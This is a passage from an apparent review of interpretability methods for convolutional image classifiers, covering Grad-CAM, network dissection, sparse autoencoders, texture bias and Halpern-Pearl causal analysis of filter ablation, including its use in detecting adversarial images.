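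The same work explains why deletion curves can mislead. ReX found four separate sufficient regions in a picture of a starfish. Removing one region leaves the other three, so the probability stays high through much of the deletion, and the deletion area is large (0.32) even though the insertion area is excellent (0.97). For a bison with only one such region, the deletion area was 0.1. Chockler and colleagues conclude that a low deletion score depends more on the network and the picture than on the explanation. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) similarly finds that when a photograph contains several objects of the same class, a map of what the output is sensitive to highlights all of them, while a map of what is sufficient need not.

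The objection about unfamiliar images applies especially to ReX, because it judges sufficiency on images that are almost entirely mask. Chockler and colleagues defend masking by pointing out that covering a cat's ear does not alter the pixels of its eye, and that a photograph with something in front of the subject is still a valid photograph. This justifies changing some pixels while keeping others fixed, but it does not show that a network treats a few pixels on a blank background as it treats the same pixels in a full scene. One of their explanations, for a ladybug, covers 0.03% of the image, which would be about 15 pixels of a 224×224 photograph. Those pixels were enough to get the answer "ladybug" with everything else masked, but the network might have given the same answer if only those pixels had been masked.

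## What the filters of the last convolutional layer respond to

Even if we know which region of a photograph matters, we still don't know what in that region the network responds to. Heat over a nurse's hair could come from the length of the hair, its texture, the curve where it meets the face, or just a dark area next to a light one. If the filters of the last convolutional layer respond to meaningful things, as Selvaraju and colleagues expect, something like a hair detector produced the heat. Researchers have looked for such detectors for about a decade, with conflicting results.

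### Three meanings of "high-level"

Features of the last convolutional layer are often called high-level, a term with three easily confused meanings. A feature can be late, meaning that many layers come before it; wide, meaning that it draws on a large part of the image; or conceptual, meaning that it matches something people have a word for, such as a wheel or a dog's head. In the traditional account of convolutional networks, late features are also wide and conceptual, because the layers build up from edges to parts to whole objects. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) calls this account the shape hypothesis.

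A filter in a late layer can respond to only a small part of the image. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built networks called BagNets by replacing many of ResNet-50's 3×3 filters with 1×1 filters, which do not widen the receptive field. In the largest BagNet, each cell of the last layer depends on only 33×33 pixels, compared with a theoretical 483×483 in ResNet-50.

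A feature in a late layer does not have to correspond to a human concept. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) took the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise places and replaced the 256 numbers in each cell with 256 random mixtures of them (a random rotation). A head that first undoes the rotation gives the same scores as before for every image, so the 256 mixtures carry the same information as the original filters in the same layer. But the mixtures matched 80% fewer distinct concepts.

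The same result is some of the best evidence that trained filters are special, because the rotation would not have changed the count if concepts were spread evenly over all possible mixtures of filters.

Later layers are not always more human-like than earlier ones. People find it harder to tell an intact object from one cut at a natural joint than from one cut at an arbitrary point. *Qualitative similarities and differences in visual object representations* reports the same pattern in the middle layers of VGG-16, but the opposite from around the fourth or fifth convolutional block onwards.

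### Network dissection

To count matches between filters and concepts, Bau and colleagues developed a procedure called network dissection. It uses Broden, a collection of more than 60,000 images with labels for 1,197 concepts, including objects, parts, materials, textures and colours. For each filter, the procedure works as follows:

1. Run the network on all the images and find the threshold that the filter's activity exceeds at only 0.5% of positions.
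2. Enlarge each feature map to the size of its image and mark the area above the threshold.
3. Compare the marked area with the area that each concept occupies, and compute their overlap.
4. Name the filter after the concept with the highest overlap, provided that the overlap is above 0.04.

With $M_k(x)$ for the area that filter $k$ marks in image $x$ and $L_c(x)$ for the area of concept $c$, the overlap is

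$$\text{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|},$$

the area the two share divided by the area they cover together.

A threshold of 0.04 can be very low. If the filter and the concept cover equally large areas, a score of 0.04 means that less than 8% of what the filter marks belongs to the concept. But leaving parts of the concept unmarked also lowers the score. If sky covers 10% of all positions and a filter marks only sky, but just 0.5% of all positions, its score is 0.05. Two filters with the same score can therefore differ greatly in how accurately their names describe what they mark.

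In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) applied a later version of the method to a VGG-16 trained to distinguish 365 kinds of scene. This version marks the top 1% of activity and uses a segmentation network to label 1,825 concepts. The 512 filters of the last convolutional layer matched 51 kinds of object, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. This layer matched more kinds of object than any other, while the number of parts matched peaked two layers earlier, at 25.

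One filter matched airplanes, although the training labels included only scenes such as "runway" and "hangar". On ImageNet photographs, which the network had never seen, a threshold on this filter's peak activity separated airplanes from other objects with a balanced accuracy of 85.6% (guessing gives 50%). The match is therefore probably not an accident of how the filter was named.

People also agree with many of the automatic names. In the 2017 study, Bau and colleagues showed raters the image patches that most strongly activated filters in AlexNet's last convolutional layer. For the 194 of 256 filters that people had already described consistently, raters accepted 71% of the automatic names and 91% of the human-written ones.

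Still, a filter's name is only the best match on a fixed list. One GoogLeNet filter responded to both white ellipsoids and jets. For a filter in AlexNet's fourth layer, human annotators chose "windows" while the procedure chose the texture "chequered", and the overlap score can't show which is right. The name also describes only the strongest 0.5% or 1% of a filter's activity, whereas CAM adds up all of it.

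### Turning filter names into explanations

In a later version of the Grad-CAM paper, Selvaraju and colleagues used these names to put explanations into words. They dissected the last convolutional layer of a VGG-16 trained on scenes, ranked its filters by Grad-CAM weight for the predicted class, and listed the names of the five highest and five lowest. For a picture classified as a bookstore, the highest included "book" and "shelf", and the lowest included "sky", "road", "water" and "car". In another picture, the heatmap correctly covered a door, but the verbal explanation didn't mention it because the filters that detected doors had overlap scores below the cutoff of 0.05.

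Such lists provide information that a heatmap lacks, but they rank filters by the weight $\alpha^c_k$ alone, not by activity, so a filter can appear on the list even if it detected nothing in the picture. In a network with average pooling and one linear layer, $\alpha^c_k$ is the same for every image, so the list for "bookstore" would be the same for every photograph. It would describe the class rather than explain the classification of any one picture. VGG-16 has a nonlinear head, so its lists can vary between images. Multiplying each weight by the filter's mean activity would fix the problem for the linear head.

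The lists also depend on the filters being named correctly. A positive weight applies to the filter, not to the concept it is named after, and a filter named "book" may respond to books, to rows of thin vertical stripes, or to both.

### Concepts spread over filters, filters shared between concepts

A name based on the images that activate a filter most strongly can be a poor description of its other responses. *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (Gale, Martin and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from AlexNet's first fully connected layer. Of the 60 images that activated one unit most strongly, 59 showed Monarch butterflies. But those 59 were only 5% of the 1,241 butterfly images in the data, and 72 butterfly images did not activate the unit at all.

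They also stress that at the threshold that best separates butterflies from other images, more than 99% of the images above the threshold don't show butterflies. This sounds worse than it is, because butterflies were rare among the 721,536 images. Even if a unit responded to every butterfly and only a tenth of the other images, 98% of the images it responded to would not show butterflies.

For each filter in the last convolutional layer, Gale and colleagues used a generative network to make 100 images that strongly activated it. They then asked people whether the images had an object, animal or place in common. At least 80% of people said yes for only 4.3% of the filters. The task differed from the human check of network dissection, which may explain why the results seem to conflict. Participants in Gale and colleagues' study saw artificial images, got no suggested name, and had to answer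 no if the images shared only a colour, shape or texture. The test also misses known meanings. Each unit in AlexNet's output layer stands for a known class, but only 59.3% of those units met the 80% threshold.

In *Net2Vec*, Fong and Vedaldi (2018) raise a better-supported objection to giving each filter one name. They point out that a network probably has to represent far more concepts than a layer has filters, so at least some concepts must be represented by combinations of filters. To test this, they gave every filter a learned weight for each concept. They marked a position as "dog", for instance, if the "dog" weights of the filters whose activations exceeded their thresholds there added up to more than zero.

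In AlexNet's last convolutional layer, combinations of filters marked where a concept appeared in an image at least as well as the best single filter for 75.7% of 682 concepts. When the task was only to decide whether an image contained the concept, the figure was 88.1%. Most of the exceptions were concepts that were very small in the images or had few training examples. Marking worked best with about 8 filters for parts and materials, 16 for objects and 128 for colours.

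Some filters also responded to several concepts. One responded to the torsos of sheep, horses and cows, which at least suggests a common theme. Others were each the best single filter for many concepts, and a substantial share of the filters were not the best for any concept.

Fong and Vedaldi's weights show what information can be extracted from the layer, which may differ from what the network's own head uses. Their results also give some support for naming individual filters after concepts. For 82% of the concepts, the filters that best matched the concept on their own tended to get larger weights in the combination. The label "dog filter" is therefore often fair for one important filter in a group, but it doesn't cover everything in the layer that carries information about dogs.

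Researchers now call a unit polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes superposition as a possible explanation. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has units by using a particular combination of units for each feature.

Sparse autoencoders are the main recent attempt to recover such mixtures. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite a layer's activity $h$ as a much longer list $z$, in which almost every number is zero, and then to rebuild the activity from that list:

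$$z = \text{ReLU}\big(W_e (h - b)\big), \qquad \hat{h} = W_d z + b'.$$

Training keeps the rebuilt activity $\hat h$ close to $h$ and keeps $z$ sparse. The hope is that each number in $z$ will represent one thing, even where each filter represents several.

The results so far are encouraging but hard to apply to Grad-CAM. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) found features that appeared meaningful and helped with tasks on unfamiliar kinds of images. But both it and *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) study vision transformers, while CAM was designed for convolutional networks. *Insights on Galaxy Evolution from Interpretable Sparse Feature Networks* (2025) notes others' use of sparse autoencoders on deep convolutional networks, but argues that two layers are too few to translate dense activity accurately,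 and builds sparsity into the convolutional network itself instead.

*Beyond the Hard Budget* (2026) measures success with the Monosemanticity Score, which is based on how similar the images that most strongly activate a feature are to each other. The AlexNet unit with 59 butterflies among its top 60 images would presumably score very well, even though it misses most butterflies. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) adds that top images can mislead when a feature does not correspond to any one place in the image.

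### Texture, shape and small patches

The shape hypothesis predicts that a network will recognise a cat by its shape even if its surface is wrong. Geirhos and colleagues tested this with 1,280 images that combined the shape of one thing with the texture of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. People and networks had to choose one of 16 categories. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time. The networks usually chose the texture:

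| | Shape | Texture |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

The bias toward texture comes more from the training data than from the network's design. When Geirhos and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet images repainted in the styles of random paintings, which made texture useless for classification, it classified images by shape 81% of the time.

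BagNets show that a network can classify images fairly accurately from small patches rather than whole objects. The version limited to patches of 33×33 pixels had the right class among its top five for 87.6% of ImageNet images, compared with about 93% for an ordinary ResNet-50. The version limited to 17×17 pixels reached 80.5%, about the same as AlexNet.

A BagNet ends in average pooling and one linear layer, so its heatmap values are the exact effects of deleting cells. Each cell depends only on its own small patch of the image, which removes most of the doubt about which pixels produced its value. But Brendel and Bethge could not have learned from the heatmap alone what the network was detecting, so they had to inspect the highest-scoring patches for each class. For the tench, a large fish, many of these patches showed fingers against a greenish background, because people who catch a tench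 like to hold it up for the camera. Someone who saw heat in the middle of such a photograph might reasonably assume that the network had recognised the fish.

Ordinary networks are also somewhat insensitive to overall shape. When Brendel and Bethge scrambled images into textures that kept local patterns but destroyed their global arrangement, VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%. Deeper networks appear to rely more on relations between distant parts of the image.

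More recently, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) dispute the emphasis on texture in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. They argue that the images with conflicting cues gave texture an unfair advantage, because it covered the background as well as the object and often included contours and other local shape. A network may also prefer texture when it conflicts with shape without relying on it in ordinary photographs. They therefore removed one kind of information at a time and measured how much of its original accuracy a network kept.

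A standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when Burgert and colleagues smoothed away the texture in images, and 83% when they cut each image into a 3×3 grid and shuffled the pieces, which disrupts the overall shape. With a 6×6 grid, which also breaks up local shapes such as an ear or a wheel, it kept only 28%, while people kept 76%. The researchers conclude that these networks rely mainly on local shape.

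However, this comparison is somewhat biased against texture. By the paper's own measurements, the smoothing filter left about half of the texture in the image, while 6×6 shuffling left less than a fifth of the shape. Shuffling also adds a grid of artificial edges, which raises the same doubt as a grey square in an occlusion test. The network might have lost much more than 20% of its accuracy if the filter had removed all the texture.

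Both sides can agree that a standard ResNet-50 does not need an object's full outline, but they disagree about which local details it uses. The answer varies with training and with the type of image. A ResNet-50 trained with modern methods kept 62% of its accuracy under 6×6 shuffling. Burgert and colleagues also found that models for medical images relied more on colour, and models for satellite and aerial images more on texture. A reader therefore cannot tell just from knowing that a network is convolutional whether heat over a lesion in a saliency map comes from the lesion's colour, border or texture.

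### Can people predict what a filter will do?

Feature visualisation is another way to find out what a filter responds to. The researcher starts with an image of random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to increase the filter's activity, until the image produces a strong response. Supporters consider such pictures better causal evidence than photographs. In photographs, dogs' eyes nearly always appear with dogs' faces, so it is hard to tell which of the two activates the filter.

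In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested whether the visualizations help people predict the result of an intervention. They took a photograph that strongly activated a filter in the network InceptionV1 and made two copies, each partly covered by a 90×90-pixel square. They placed one square where it reduced the filter's activity most and the other where it reduced it least. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the filter more, so guessing would be right half the time.

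Each participant saw either nine generated pictures, nine photographs that strongly activated the filter, a mixture of the two, photographs with everything but the most important patch blurred, or no references. Participants were right 60% of the time without references and about 67% of the time with generated pictures. The other kinds of reference worked almost as well as the generated pictures or equally well. Two of the researchers also took the test and did only slightly better than the paid participants.

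Simple rules that ignored the filter did nearly as well. Always choosing the copy with less of the main object covered was right 63% of the time, as was always choosing the copy whose square hid the less varied patch. So most of what people could predict came from general knowledge about photographs, and the pictures of what most activates the filter added a few percentage points.

The conditions were favourable in some ways, since the photographs were among those that activated the filter most and the two squares were at opposite extremes. However, a large square may cover several features at once, and the experiment sampled filters from nine layers, not just the last. Some filters were easy, including one that apparently responded to a yellow and black pattern. For most filters, participants performed close to chance or slightly above it.

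A picture of the input that most strongly activates a filter can also be misleading in principle. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, describe a unit that responds to images of random noise. A method that searches for the best input for this unit may produce a plain grey square, which looks nothing like the images that activate it. They argue that researchers too often treat such pictures as findings when they are only a source of hypotheses.

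### A warm patch on a cat

Leavitt and Morcos make the same complaint about saliency maps. In their example, a heatmap highlights a cat's ears, and the viewer concludes that the ears did the most to make the network see a cat. But the same heat could equally come from a response to fur, to pointed ears, or to the outline of the head against the background. Bau and colleagues describe this as the difference between where a network looks and what it is looking for.

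For CAM and Grad-CAM, the formula itself guarantees this limitation, because each cell's value is a sum over filters and different filters can produce the same sum. Suppose that in the two-filter network, filter 1 responds to fur and filter 2 to grass. A second network has the same fur filter, but its other filter responds to both fur and grass, so its feature map is the sum of the original two. If the second network has class weights of 4 and −1 instead of 3 and −1, then

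$$3\begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 4 \end{pmatrix} - \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 2 \\ 2 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \;=\; 4\begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 4 \end{pmatrix} - \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 2 \\ 2 & 4 \end{pmatrix} \;=\; \begin{pmatrix} 12 & -2 \\ -2 & 12 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The two networks have the same score and the same heatmap, although only one has a separate filter for grass. The random rotation of AlexNet's last convolutional layer would also leave the Grad-CAM map exactly the same, because the gradients rotate in the same way as the filters, even though most of the matches between filters and concepts disappear.

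Keeping a separate map for each filter would preserve some of this information, but each map would still need interpreting, and the location of a filter's response does not always show what the filter responds to. In the image of the cat with elephant skin, the cat's shape and the elephant's texture occupy the same pixels, so a viewer could not tell from even a perfectly sharp and accurate map which of the two had raised a score.

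Networks that rely on a cat's fur, its ears or the outline of its head could all produce the same heatmap. Changing one of these properties while leaving the others alone would distinguish them. If a network relies on fur, smoothing the fur inside the highlighted region should lower the score for "cat", while rounding off the ears should make little difference. If it relies on the ears, the results should be reversed. If it relies on the outline of the head, blending that edge into the background should lower the score more than either of the other changes.

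## Removing filters to find causes

A heatmap adds all the filters together, so it cannot identify one filter as the cause of an answer. An experimenter can try to identify one by removing a filter, which means setting its whole feature map to zero, and running the head again. For VGG-16 this takes 512 runs, one for each filter in the last convolutional layer. Each run gives the exact effect of removing that filter. When removing a filter changes nothing, it is hard to tell whether the filter was a cause, since another filter may have been enough for the same answer.

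### Actual causes

An actual cause is a cause of one particular outcome, such as the faulty brakes in last night's accident, rather than a general law such as "smoking causes lung cancer". The simplest criterion is the but-for test used in law, under which A caused B if B would not have happened without A. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, illustrates how this test can fail. Two children, Suzy and Billy, throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it. Her throw fails the test because Billy's aim was just as good, so the bottle would have broken without her.

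Halpern and Pearl's solution is to apply the but-for test while holding some other part of the situation fixed. They start from a structural causal model, which is a set of variables with an equation for each. In such a model, X = x is an actual cause of an outcome under these conditions:

1. X did have the value x, and the outcome did occur.
2. With some other variables held fixed, a different value of X would have prevented the outcome.
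3. If X is a group of variables, no smaller part of the group meets the other conditions.

The versions of the definition differ in what one may hold fixed. The original version of 2001 and the updated one of 2005 allow other variables to be held at values they did not actually have. One may suppose that Billy never threw, and then whether the bottle breaks depends on Suzy's throw. Both versions add checks so that the same method does not make Billy's throw a cause. Halpern's modified version of 2015 is stricter and simpler, because it only allows variables to be held at their actual values. Billy did throw, so one can't suppose that he didn't. But his rock did not hit the bottle, and if that fact is held fixed, the bottle stays whole without Suzy's throw. Holding variables at their actual values never makes the bottle's breaking depend on Billy's throw.

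Halpern proves that a single variable that passes the but-for test is an actual cause under all three versions of the definition. He also admits that he knows of no convincing argument that any one version is right, and he defends the modified version by how well it handles difficult cases.

### Two filters, either of which is enough

Suppose the score for a class is min(1, a + b), where a and b are the mean activities of two filters, and both are 1 on some image. The score is 1, and removing either filter alone leaves it at 1, but removing both reduces it to 0. This is a smaller version of the earlier example of two interchangeable inputs, and it has the same form as Halpern's example of a forest fire that either lightning or a dropped match would have been enough to start.

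| Criterion | Filter a | Filter b | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| But-for test | Not a cause | Not a cause | Cause |
| Original and updated definitions | Cause | Cause | Not a cause, since a smaller one exists |
| Modified definition | Part of a cause | Part of a cause | Cause |

Under the original and updated definitions, we can set b to 0, and the score then depends on a. The modified definition doesn't allow this because b was actually 1, so only a and b together count as a cause.

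The Halpern-Pearl versions differ less than they appear to in the table. In their pixel-masking program ReX, Chockler and colleagues allow each pixel only its own value or a masking colour, and treat the pixels as independent. Under those restrictions, the parts of causes in the modified definition are exactly the causes in the original one. Chockler and colleagues also follow Halpern's convention of calling a part of a cause a cause. The same reasoning applies to filters that are either intact or removed, and only the but-for test misses both filters.

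The verdict can change again if the model includes the head's hidden units. Here are two heads that use one ReLU unit each:

$$S = 1 - \max(0,\ 1 - a - b) \qquad\text{and}\qquad S = a + \max(0,\ b - a).$$

Both heads give a score of 1 if at least one filter is intact and 0 if neither is. On this image, the ReLU unit outputs 0 in both heads. With that unit frozen at 0, the first head gives a score of 1 whatever happens to the filters, so a and b remain parts of a joint cause. In the second head, removing a while the unit is frozen lowers the score to 0, so a is a cause by itself and b is not part of any cause. Filter b is like Billy because it would have raised the score if a had been missing, but with a intact, the ReLU unit blocked its effect.

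The verdict changes in the same way when Halpern adds a variable to the forest-fire example, and he considers it a virtue that the answer depends on which details the modeller cares about. For a network, this dependence also matters in practice, because no experiment that only removes these filters and reads the score can distinguish the two heads.

### Responsibility and blame

*Responsibility and Blame*, by Chockler and Halpern, replaces a yes-or-no judgment of causation with the degree of responsibility that ReX assigns to pixels, 1/(k + 1). In general, k is the smallest number of other variables that must change before the outcome depends on the supposed cause. Something that is not a cause has responsibility 0. If a candidate wins an election 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before any single vote became decisive, so each voter's responsibility is 1/6. In a 6–5 victory, each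 winning vote has responsibility 1. In the two-filter example, with only the filters and the score as variables, each filter has responsibility 1/2.

Each filter's Shapley value is also 1/2, but the two measures differ. Responsibilities need not add up to the outcome. In the 11–0 election they add up to 11/6, while the Shapley values are 1/11 each and add up to 1. If the head were max(0, a + b − 1), so that the score needed both filters, each filter's Shapley value would still be 1/2, but its responsibility would rise to 1. So responsibility, unlike the Shapley value, shows whether a filter has a backup. Chockler and Halpern therefore suggest using it to measure how well a system tolerates the failure of its components.

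Blame is expected responsibility for someone who does not know all the facts. In Chockler and Halpern's example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, but only one rifle has live bullets and nobody knows which. The marksman with that rifle has responsibility 1 for the death and the others have 0, but each has a blame of 1/10. There is no comparable uncertainty about a trained network and a given photograph, so blame is more useful for describing a filter over many photographs. A filter with responsibility 1 on a tenth of the pictures of nurses and 0 on the rest would have a blame of 1/10 for that class. This describes the filter's average role across the class but does not explain any one answer.

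*Causal Explanation of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Debbi, 2021) applies these ideas to image classifiers. Its method, CexCNN, measures each filter's importance by counterfactual reasoning, weights the filters by responsibility and blame, and projects the result onto the image as a heatmap. Debbi also uses the weights to prune the network, which means deleting its less important filters to make it smaller. Responsibility suits pruning better than the but-for test because, in the two-filter example, each filter looks useless when removed alone, but pruning both would destroy the score.

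Computing exact responsibilities is infeasible for a real network. A layer of 512 filters has 130,816 pairs and about 22 million triples, and testing a filter with many backups would require removing much larger groups. Any practical method can search only some of these groups.

*SUNY* compares CexCNN's heatmaps with Grad-CAM's on three networks and two collections of photographs, using deletion and insertion curves, and Grad-CAM does slightly better in all twelve comparisons. For VGG-16 on ImageNet, the area under the deletion curve (lower is better) is 0.110 for Grad-CAM and 0.116 for CexCNN, and the area under the insertion curve (higher is better) is 0.611 for Grad-CAM and 0.603 for CexCNN. This is weak evidence against the filter weights because, as with Ablation-CAM, a correct weight for a whole filter can still produce a misleading map of the cells.

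### CausAdv's removal test

Debbi's later method, CausAdv, is instead meant to detect adversarial examples, images altered almost invisibly to make a network give a wrong answer. It removes the filters of the last convolutional layer one at a time and records how far the probability of the predicted class falls. Debbi calls a filter causal if removing it lowers the probability by any amount, and non-causal otherwise.

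Debbi cites Halpern and Pearl and calls the filters actual causes, but CausAdv applies a but-for test to a probability. It counts a filter as causal if removing it, with all the others intact, lowers the probability of the predicted class. It would therefore classify both filters in the example as non-causal. Saying that a filter passes this test is a legitimate causal claim, but it is narrower than the term "actual cause" suggests and, like any claim about a class probability, depends on the rival classes too. Debbi also describes the Halpern-Pearl definition as dividing the variables into a causal set W and a non-causal set Z. In Chockler and Halpern's statement of the definition, however, Z contains the suspected cause and the variables that connect it to the outcome, and W contains the variables to hold fixed.

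For the main experiment, Debbi used VGG-16 and 6,000 ImageNet photographs, six from each of 1,000 classes. Each photograph yields a profile of 512 removal effects. The prototype for each class is the photograph to which the network gives the highest probability for that class. The detector correlates an image's profile with every prototype's profile and flags the image if its predicted class is not among the five best matches. An attack is targeted if it aims at a particular wrong class and untargeted if it aims at any wrong class.

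| Images | Flagged, targeted attack | Flagged, untargeted attack |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM (one step along the gradient) | 91.4% | 81.7% |
| PGD (many small steps) | 85.8% | 82.8% |
| BIM (many small steps) | 100% | 100% |
| C&W (optimisation) | 66.1% | 68.3% |
| Square (random search) | not applicable | 66.0% |

The detector also flagged 29.8% of the unaltered photographs. If one image in a hundred were adversarial, about 97% of the flagged images would be unaltered, even if the detector caught every adversarial one. On CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny images in ten classes, the false-alarm rate was 10.1%.

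The same figures do show that the profiles of removal effects carry information about the class. For 4,211 of the 6,000 unaltered photographs, the predicted class was among the five best matches out of 1,000, whereas guessing would succeed for about 30. But the filters with the largest effects on one picture of a class are often not those with the largest effects on another. When Debbi required an image's top causal filters to match the top filters of its prototype, only 1,400 to 1,675 of the unaltered photographs passed, depending on how many filters were compared.

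### Images with no causal filters

CausAdv tests the Basic Iterative Method (BIM), an attack that repeatedly makes small changes to an image's pixels. Debbi found no causal filters for BIM images made from ImageNet photographs, because every removal effect was zero. Limiting the attack to half its usual strength gave the same result. Debbi interprets this as a complete disruption of the network's causal features.

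The filters must have had some part in the answer. In VGG-16, the last convolutional layer is the only route from the image to the output, so with all 512 of its filters removed, the head receives the same input and gives the same answer for every image. The targeted attacks aimed at 1,000 different classes, and most of them succeeded, so removing every filter would change the answer for nearly all of these images. For each image where it would, there is some smallest group of filters whose removal changes the answer, and under the modified definition that group is an actual cause.

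A likely explanation is that softmax saturates when one class is far ahead, so changes in the scores hardly affect its output. Suppose there are two classes, and removing a filter reduces the predicted class's score lead by 2.

| Lead before removal | Lead after removal | Probability before | Probability after | Fall in probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.46 |
| 20 | 18 | 0.999999998 | 0.999999985 | 0.000000013 |

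Removing the filter changes the scores by the same amount in both rows. When the lead is 20, however, the probability changes by only about one part in a hundred million. The 32-bit arithmetic that neural networks commonly use cannot represent such a small difference this close to 1, so both probabilities are rounded to exactly 1 and the recorded effect is zero. Yet if no filter adds more than 2 to the lead and at least eleven add 2, removing eleven of those puts the rival ahead. Each of them then has responsibility 1/11 for the answer, although CausAdv would classify none of them as causal.

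We can infer from this arithmetic that saturation produced the BIM result, though Debbi does not report this. Several of Debbi's other findings fit this explanation. An attack that takes many steps can keep widening the lead after the answer has changed, and PGD, which also works in many steps, brought the removal effects close to zero when Debbi doubled its strength. Untargeted FGSM takes a single step, and its images had notably low probabilities and removal effects that did not vanish. On CIFAR-10, where BIM changed the answer for only about 6% to 10% of images, the BIM images had fewer filters with zero effect than the unaltered ones did.

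Saturation alone does not explain why BIM and PGD, two closely related attacks, differ so much. At the standard strength, PGD images had profiles much like those of ordinary photographs. Different step sizes or numbers of steps might explain the difference. Redundancy is another possible explanation for the zero effects, since removing one of several interchangeable filters would also change nothing. Repeating the removals and recording the lead in score instead of the probability would distinguish redundancy from saturation. Removing each important filter would shrink the lead under saturation but leave it unchanged under redundancy.

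### Necessary filters and sufficient filters

Removing a filter tests whether it is necessary. One can also remove everything else, to test whether what remains is sufficient. *SUNY* scores a group of filters F in both ways:

$$E_N(F) = \frac{P - P_{\text{without } F}}{P}, \qquad E_S(F) = \frac{P_{\text{only } F}}{P},$$

where P is the probability of the class with all filters intact. If the output min(1, a + b) is a probability, filter a has a necessity of 0 and a sufficiency of 1. So does filter b, while the pair scores 1 on both. The combination of low necessity and high sufficiency is the mark of a filter with a backup.

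To give each filter its own weight, *SUNY* then takes Shapley values, averaging the difference a filter makes to E_N and to E_S over many groups of other filters. This creates a problem, because averaging over all orders and all the filters in the layer makes necessity and sufficiency identical. Removing filters one at a time takes the network through the same states as adding them back in reverse order, so each filter makes the same difference in both directions. In the two-filter example, necessity and sufficiency are both 1/2 for each filter.

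*SUNY*'s necessity and sufficiency maps differ because it does not average over all the filters. For necessity, it first selects the filters with the highest individual necessity and leaves the others in place. For sufficiency, it selects those with the highest individual sufficiency and removes the others. Selecting by individual necessity reintroduces the but-for test. Filters a and b each have an individual necessity of 0, so if other filters have even small effects, the method can drop both before the averaging that would have given them a nonzero score. The sufficiency map would still include them, so it is worth computing both maps.

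In one photograph of a dog-sled, *SUNY* found the sled necessary and the dog sufficient for the network's answer. For VGG-16 on ImageNet, the filter version improved modestly on Grad-CAM, with areas under the deletion and insertion curves of 0.102 and 0.639, against 0.110 and 0.611. But sufficiency tests put a network in an unusual state, much as masking most of a photograph does. A head that has always received the output of hundreds of filters receives the output of only a few, so its answer may be weak evidence of what those few contributed when the rest were present.

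### Removing a group of selected filters

If removing one filter at a time can miss redundant filters, removing several related ones together should reveal more. Chouman, Sasaki and colleagues (2026), in *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability*, did this with a small network trained on CIFAR-10. They first recorded which class each filter responded to most selectively. Then, for each of the ten classes, they took 100 correctly classified test images, removed eight filters that responded most selectively to that class, and ran the images again.

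Accuracy on these images fell from 100% to 61.7%. Removing eight random filters lowered it by 3.6 percentage points. In nine of the ten classes, removing the selected filters lowered accuracy clearly more than removing random ones. The exception was deer, where the gap was 4.7 points.

This is good evidence that selective filters matter to the classes they respond to, and it comes from an intervention rather than a correlation. It isn't specific to the last convolutional layer, because Chouman and colleagues drew on an index of all 224 filters in the network's three convolutional layers (32, 64 and 128 filters). Some of the selected filters were certainly in the last layer, since those listed for "dog" include numbers 81 and 122, and no other layer has that many filters.

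The random control also matches the selected filters in number but not in activity. Filters chosen because they respond to dogs will be active on pictures of dogs, while many random filters may be nearly inactive, so zeroing them would change little. Removing eight filters that are equally active on these pictures but associated with other classes would test more directly whether selectivity matters.

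The damage grew unevenly with the number of filters removed. The gap between removing selected filters and removing random ones was 11.2 points for three filters, 25.3 for five and 34.7 for eight. The first three added about 4 points each, and the next two added about 7 each, although they ranked lower. Redundancy would produce this pattern, because removing a filter does more damage once its backups are gone. Measuring accuracy would also produce it, because a shrinking lead for the correct answer doesn't affect accuracy until the network's answer changes.

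In a second experiment, Chouman and colleagues multiplied the activity of selected filters by 30, 50 or 70 to make the network assign images to a different class. This worked in 76.3% of trials, compared with 6.7% for random filters. The selected filters can therefore change the network's classification, but the activity levels were far above normal, so the result is weaker evidence about what the filters do with an ordinary photograph.

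### What to put in a removed filter's place

After ReLU, a feature map of zeros means that the filter detected its pattern nowhere in the image. This is normal for a filter that is usually inactive, but the head has rarely received such a map from a filter that is active on almost every photograph. Zeroing that filter may therefore change the head's output as much because the input is unusual as because the filter is missing. A common alternative is to replace the filter's activity with its average over many images.

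With CAM's simple head, the two choices are easy to compare. If filter k has class weight $w_k$, mean activity $m_k$ on this image and average activity $\bar m_k$ over many images, its removal lowers the class score by

$$w_k m_k \ \text{(zero)} \qquad\text{or}\qquad w_k (m_k - \bar m_k) \ \text{(average)}.$$

In the two-filter network, with weights of 3 and −1 and means of 2 and 1, zeroing filter 1 lowered the score by 6 and zeroing filter 2 raised it by 1. Suppose that over many photographs filter 1 averages 2 and filter 2 averages 0. Replacing filter 1 with its average leaves the score unchanged, while replacing filter 2 with its average raises the score by 1, so filter 2 now ranks as the more important. The ranking of filters can reverse because their averages differ, whereas the ranking of cells stays the same when they all receive the same replacement.

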